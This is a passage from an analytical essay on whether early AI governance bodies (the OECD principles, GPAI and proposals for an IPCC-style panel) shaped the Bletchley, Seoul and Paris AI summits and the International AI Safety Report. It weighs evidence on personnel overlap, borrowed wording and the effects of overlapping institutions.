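None of this appears in the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the mandate for what became the International AI Safety Report. Like the IPCC's reports, the planned report would summarise existing research without recommending policies, but on the "narrowly defined" subject of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Apart from that narrow subject, the British design was closer to the IPCC than the Canadian and French plan had been. The two plans probably resemble each other because both copied the IPCC.

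Bengio's team publishes on its own responsibility, as GPAI's experts did, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The British wanted a report before the next summit, about six months away, and line-by-line approval would have taken too long. That deadline explains the choice well enough without GPAI's influence, and the mandate mentions GPAI only among the bodies whose work the report should inform and complement.

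By 2023 the comparison with the IPCC was also easy to find. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) notes that Guterres, Sunak and Sam Altman had all called for a new AI body modelled on institutions such as the IPCC or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporters of a panel in 2018 and 2019 may have helped make the idea familiar, but there is no direct evidence that their proposals reached Sunak or his advisers.

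Roberts and colleagues also doubted that an IPCC for AI could work without a long history of scientific cooperation. Bengio's team partly answered this doubt by publishing an interim report in May 2024. The UK Government announced that the report's advisory panel included experts from 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN. Scientists could evidently assess the evidence without that history, but it is less clear that governments will accept such an assessment as a basis for negotiation, which the IPCC's supporters valued most.

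### People who worked on both

Several people took part in the early work and later held positions connected with the summits or the UN bodies.

| Person | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chair of GPAI's responsible AI group | Chair of the International AI Safety Report; Co-Chair of the UN Scientific Panel |
| Jack Clark | OECD expert group and GPAI's responsible AI group, while at OpenAI | Co-founder of Anthropic, which took part in the Bletchley testing agreement |
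| Amandeep Singh Gill | Led the staff of the UN's digital cooperation panel | UN technology envoy when Guterres convened the AI advisory body |
| Jade Leung | Co-wrote the 2019 advice to the UN from Cambridge and Oxford | Chief technology officer of the British AI institute |
| Nicolas Miailhe | OECD expert group | Co-wrote the 2025 proposal to reform the summits |

GPAI was a place where such people could get to know each other. The OECD lists Clark and Miailhe as participants in its expert group. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI* (2020) names 30 members of the group that Bengio and the French roboticist Raja Chatila led, including Clark and a researcher from DeepMind. Stuart Russell attended as an observer. The group hired The Future Society, the think tank Miailhe co-founded, to carry out its first project. ActuIA lists Miailhe with Bengio and Chatila in a session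 at GPAI's second summit.

These contacts may have been useful later, but they do not explain the most important appointment, the choice of Bengio to lead the report. Science Business had called him GPAI's "star recruit" in 2020, so he was already famous when he joined. When the British government appointed him, it introduced him as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, but did not mention his work for GPAI. Leung had worked at OpenAI before joining the British institute, and that may have mattered more to her appointment than a submission to the UN.

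The group's work in 2020 had little to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Its members decided to set up committees on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance. The governance committee was to consider how to certify and audit AI systems, including for safety, but no committee focused on the most capable models or on loss of human control.

This pattern fits Allan Dafoe's prediction that governance research would matter mainly through the people it trained. It supports the prediction only partly, because a list of careers cannot show that anyone's early experience changed a later decision. People who were prominent in AI in 2019 were likely to be prominent in 2023 anyway.

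The same problem affects comparisons between governments. The ten countries and the EU that joined the testing agreement at Bletchley are all listed as founding members in GPAI's 2020 statement. The same eleven signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Four other founders, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Slovenia, joined neither.

GPAI may have accustomed these governments to working together on AI. But eight of the eleven were the G7 countries and the EU, which had been meeting for decades. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that the British described the second day's participants as a small group "with shared values". GPAI's founders had also chosen each other for their shared democratic values. Applying that test to countries with a strong interest in AI would have produced a similar list.

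### Whether the summits would have happened anyway

The timing is the strongest evidence that the early work did not bring about the summits. When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, the OECD principles were four years old and GPAI was almost three. Neither had recently changed in a way that would explain his decision, whereas ChatGPT, the public warnings from scientists and his meeting with company leaders had all come in the previous seven months. The older bodies may still have made the summit easier to organise.

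Britain also went outside the existing bodies, mainly because the summit's organisers thought they were slow. Britain could negotiate with companies without them. Sunak had secured a promise of access to models in June 2023, and in July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies without using the OECD or GPAI.

GPAI had almost no visible role at Bletchley. In his closing speech, Sunak said the testing agreement built on the G7's Hiroshima Process and on GPAI, but the UK government's text of that agreement mentions neither. Participants praised GPAI's applied research and welcomed India's coming chairmanship, which reads more like diplomatic courtesy than evidence that GPAI had shaped the summit. In its account of the preparations, the UK government said it had consulted many organisations and named several, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the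 Hiroshima Process, but not GPAI.

The older bodies made a more definite contribution by dealing with other subjects. When the UK Government announced the summit's aims, it promised to build on work at the UN, the OECD, GPAI and elsewhere. In its introduction to the summit, it said it wanted to concentrate on misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it, and argued that misinformation, bias and automation were better addressed through existing international work.

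The organisers could answer governments that wanted a broader agenda by pointing to the OECD and GPAI, which probably helped them keep the summit narrow. Whether that was a benefit depends on one's view of the agenda. People who considered catastrophic risk a distraction could regret that the two bodies had made it easier for Sunak to leave out other harms.

Velasco and colleagues, who wanted the summits to continue, wrote that the meetings "address gaps left by broader initiatives" such as those of the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the UN. Supporters and sceptics of the early work can both accept this. Supporters can say that the early work covered the general questions, so the summits could concentrate on the most dangerous models, while sceptics can say that the older bodies left out the subject that later alarmed governments most, so Britain had to start again. Without those bodies the gap would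 have been larger, and Sunak would have had at least as much reason to call a meeting.

There is little reason to think the first summit would have come later without the early work. It is more plausible that it would have achieved less. Twenty-eight countries had to agree on a text in a few weeks, and they covered privacy, fairness and human rights in a few sentences. If these governments had never discussed those subjects before, some might have insisted on settling them first. But this is a guess, because the negotiations were private. Most of the countries had also accepted similar language through UNESCO, so they would have had agreed wording even without the OECD.

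Kerry and colleagues make the most direct claim that the early work helped. They write that research and discussion at the OECD and GPAI gave governments a common understanding of AI, which "enabled" the G7, the OECD and others to agree faster. They persuasively trace a route from the G7's 2016 meeting through the OECD principles to the Hiroshima Process. But they do not compare these talks with any that lacked such preparation, and their claim is more about the G7 and the OECD than the summits. One of the four, Andrew Wyckoff, used to head the OECD directorate that worked on the principles, so he knows the history well but has an interest in how people judge it.

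The premise that the summits would have come later or achieved less without the early work therefore has the weakest evidence of the three. Drafts of the Bletchley Declaration could strengthen that evidence if they showed negotiators using the OECD's wording to settle a dispute. Interviews with the officials who ran both sets of talks could also help.

### A closer connection with Paris

The early work has more in common with the Paris summit, which turned away from catastrophic risk, than with Bletchley, which began with it. Emmanuel Macron was president when France proposed the International Panel on AI and when it hosted the Paris summit. In 2018 he and Justin Trudeau wanted AI that was human-centric and grounded in "human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". Each of the five workstreams in Paris roughly matches one of the eight themes they suggested for the panel.

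| Theme suggested for the panel, 2018 | Workstream in Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Equity, responsibility and public good | Public-interest AI |
| Future of work | Future of work |
| Acceptance and adoption of AI | Innovation |
| Trust in AI | Trust in AI |
| Governance, laws and justice | Global governance |

Such broad headings would fit many conferences on AI policy, and adoption and innovation match only loosely. The themes include neither misuse nor loss of control, the two dangers that the British put first at Bletchley. GPAI is another link, because its Paris centre had supported working groups on the future of work and on innovation.

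The clearest borrowing comes from the summit's working group on governance. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led it, wrote that "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" already dealt with most of the important issues. That phrase is the OECD's title for its five principles. They then listed all five nearly word for word, without naming the OECD.

Singh and Verdier used the OECD's current heading for its second principle, "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy", adding a reference to the rule of law in front. In 2019 the heading had been "human-centred values and fairness". Governments adopted the revision in May 2024, shortly before the group began its work.

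The group added a few newer subjects, including linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to computing and other resources. But its members reached no conclusion on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, although compatible rules had been one of the main hopes for the OECD principles six years earlier, in 2019.

Governments also referred to older bodies differently at each summit. The Bletchley signatories mentioned only "existing international fora" and named no AI body. The leaders in Seoul named both the OECD and GPAI, according to the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Paris signatories listed the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and others near the start of their statement. They left out GPAI, which France had co-founded and which had merged its work with the OECD's seven months earlier.

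There is therefore better evidence that the early principles shaped the Paris summit than that they shaped Bletchley. This does not show that they caused the change of direction. France wanted investment and a stronger AI industry, and would probably have moved the summit towards adoption whatever the OECD had written. Macron's own views could account for much of the resemblance between 2018 and 2025. The OECD principles also include safety, which Singh and Verdier kept on their list, so the principles were not a reason to drop the subject.

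The principles made it easier for France to present its agenda as a return to values that governments already shared. People who had hoped in 2019 that broad principles would help bring about controls on dangerous AI could find this result uncomfortable, because the same broad language was just as useful at a summit that set such controls aside.

### Whether the early bodies got in the way

The early work could also have done harm by adding to the number of AI bodies. A government that belongs to several AI bodies can claim to be acting on the problem, even if none of them achieves much. Each new body needs time from the same few officials and experts, and a mandate that overlaps with others carries less authority.

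Roberts and colleagues, writing soon after Bletchley, called the existing arrangements a weak regime complex. There were some links, as when the G7 drew on the OECD's work, but most bodies worked separately. Four international organisations were writing technical standards for AI, so companies could choose the standards that suited them. By March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO on the proposed tools. The G20's principles were vague enough for members to apply them in opposite ways. Roberts and colleagues gave the example of fairness, which the EU invoked to restrict facial recognition while China allowed systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

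These are good reasons to think the older bodies were weak, but they do not show that those bodies delayed the summits. At the UN, competition from UNESCO and GPAI may have contributed to the three-year wait for an advisory body. Britain organised its summit in about five months, and no government is known to have argued that the OECD or GPAI made the summit unnecessary. Overlap with other bodies has been a greater problem for the summits since then. After Paris, some European officials considered asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN and GPAI.

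Roberts and colleagues wanted to give existing bodies more resources and better ways to share information, set common goals and settle conflicts, rather than replace them with a central one. They expected rivalry between states and the poor condition of international institutions to prevent a strong new organisation, and feared that several smaller ones would divide authority further. The OECD could supply expert advice for the time being, ideally at the G20's request, since the G20 had already given it a similar job in international tax policy. A request from the G20 would help with the objection that the OECD is mainly European, which could lead some states to ignore its advice.

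On this view, the summits and safety institutes themselves added to the crowding. Roberts and colleagues noted that Britain had founded its institute alone, that other countries had shown little enthusiasm for it, and that it would struggle to become the recognised centre of expertise. That judgement is now partly out of date, because the institute coordinates a network of ten members. However, the network excludes China and has no authority over the OECD or the UN.

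In a commentary Brookings published on the first day of the Paris summit, Kerry and colleagues see the overlap as a strength. They compare AI governance to the internet, where messages can take another route if one connection fails. With several bodies, a failure or a blocked negotiation in one need not stop the others. Small groups of similar countries can move quickly and pass their results to larger ones. Governments can also try different approaches at once and see which work, which is useful when nobody knows how the technology will develop.

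Bletchley supports this argument, since Britain could act without waiting for the UN. So does the period after Paris, when Bengio's team and the institutes continued the safety work that the main summit had neglected. A single organisation with a new host and new priorities might have ended that work.

The comparison with the internet is weaker where governments disagree about the goal. A message arrives unchanged whichever route it takes across the internet, because all the networks follow the same technical rules, but moving a discussion from the UN to the G7 changes the members, the priorities and usually the outcome. Kerry and colleagues accept that larger groups will find less common ground, but they say little about governments that choose a forum to avoid an obligation. The United States now rejects the UN Scientific Panel while using the institutes' network to promote its own interests,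 and China has founded its own AI organisation.
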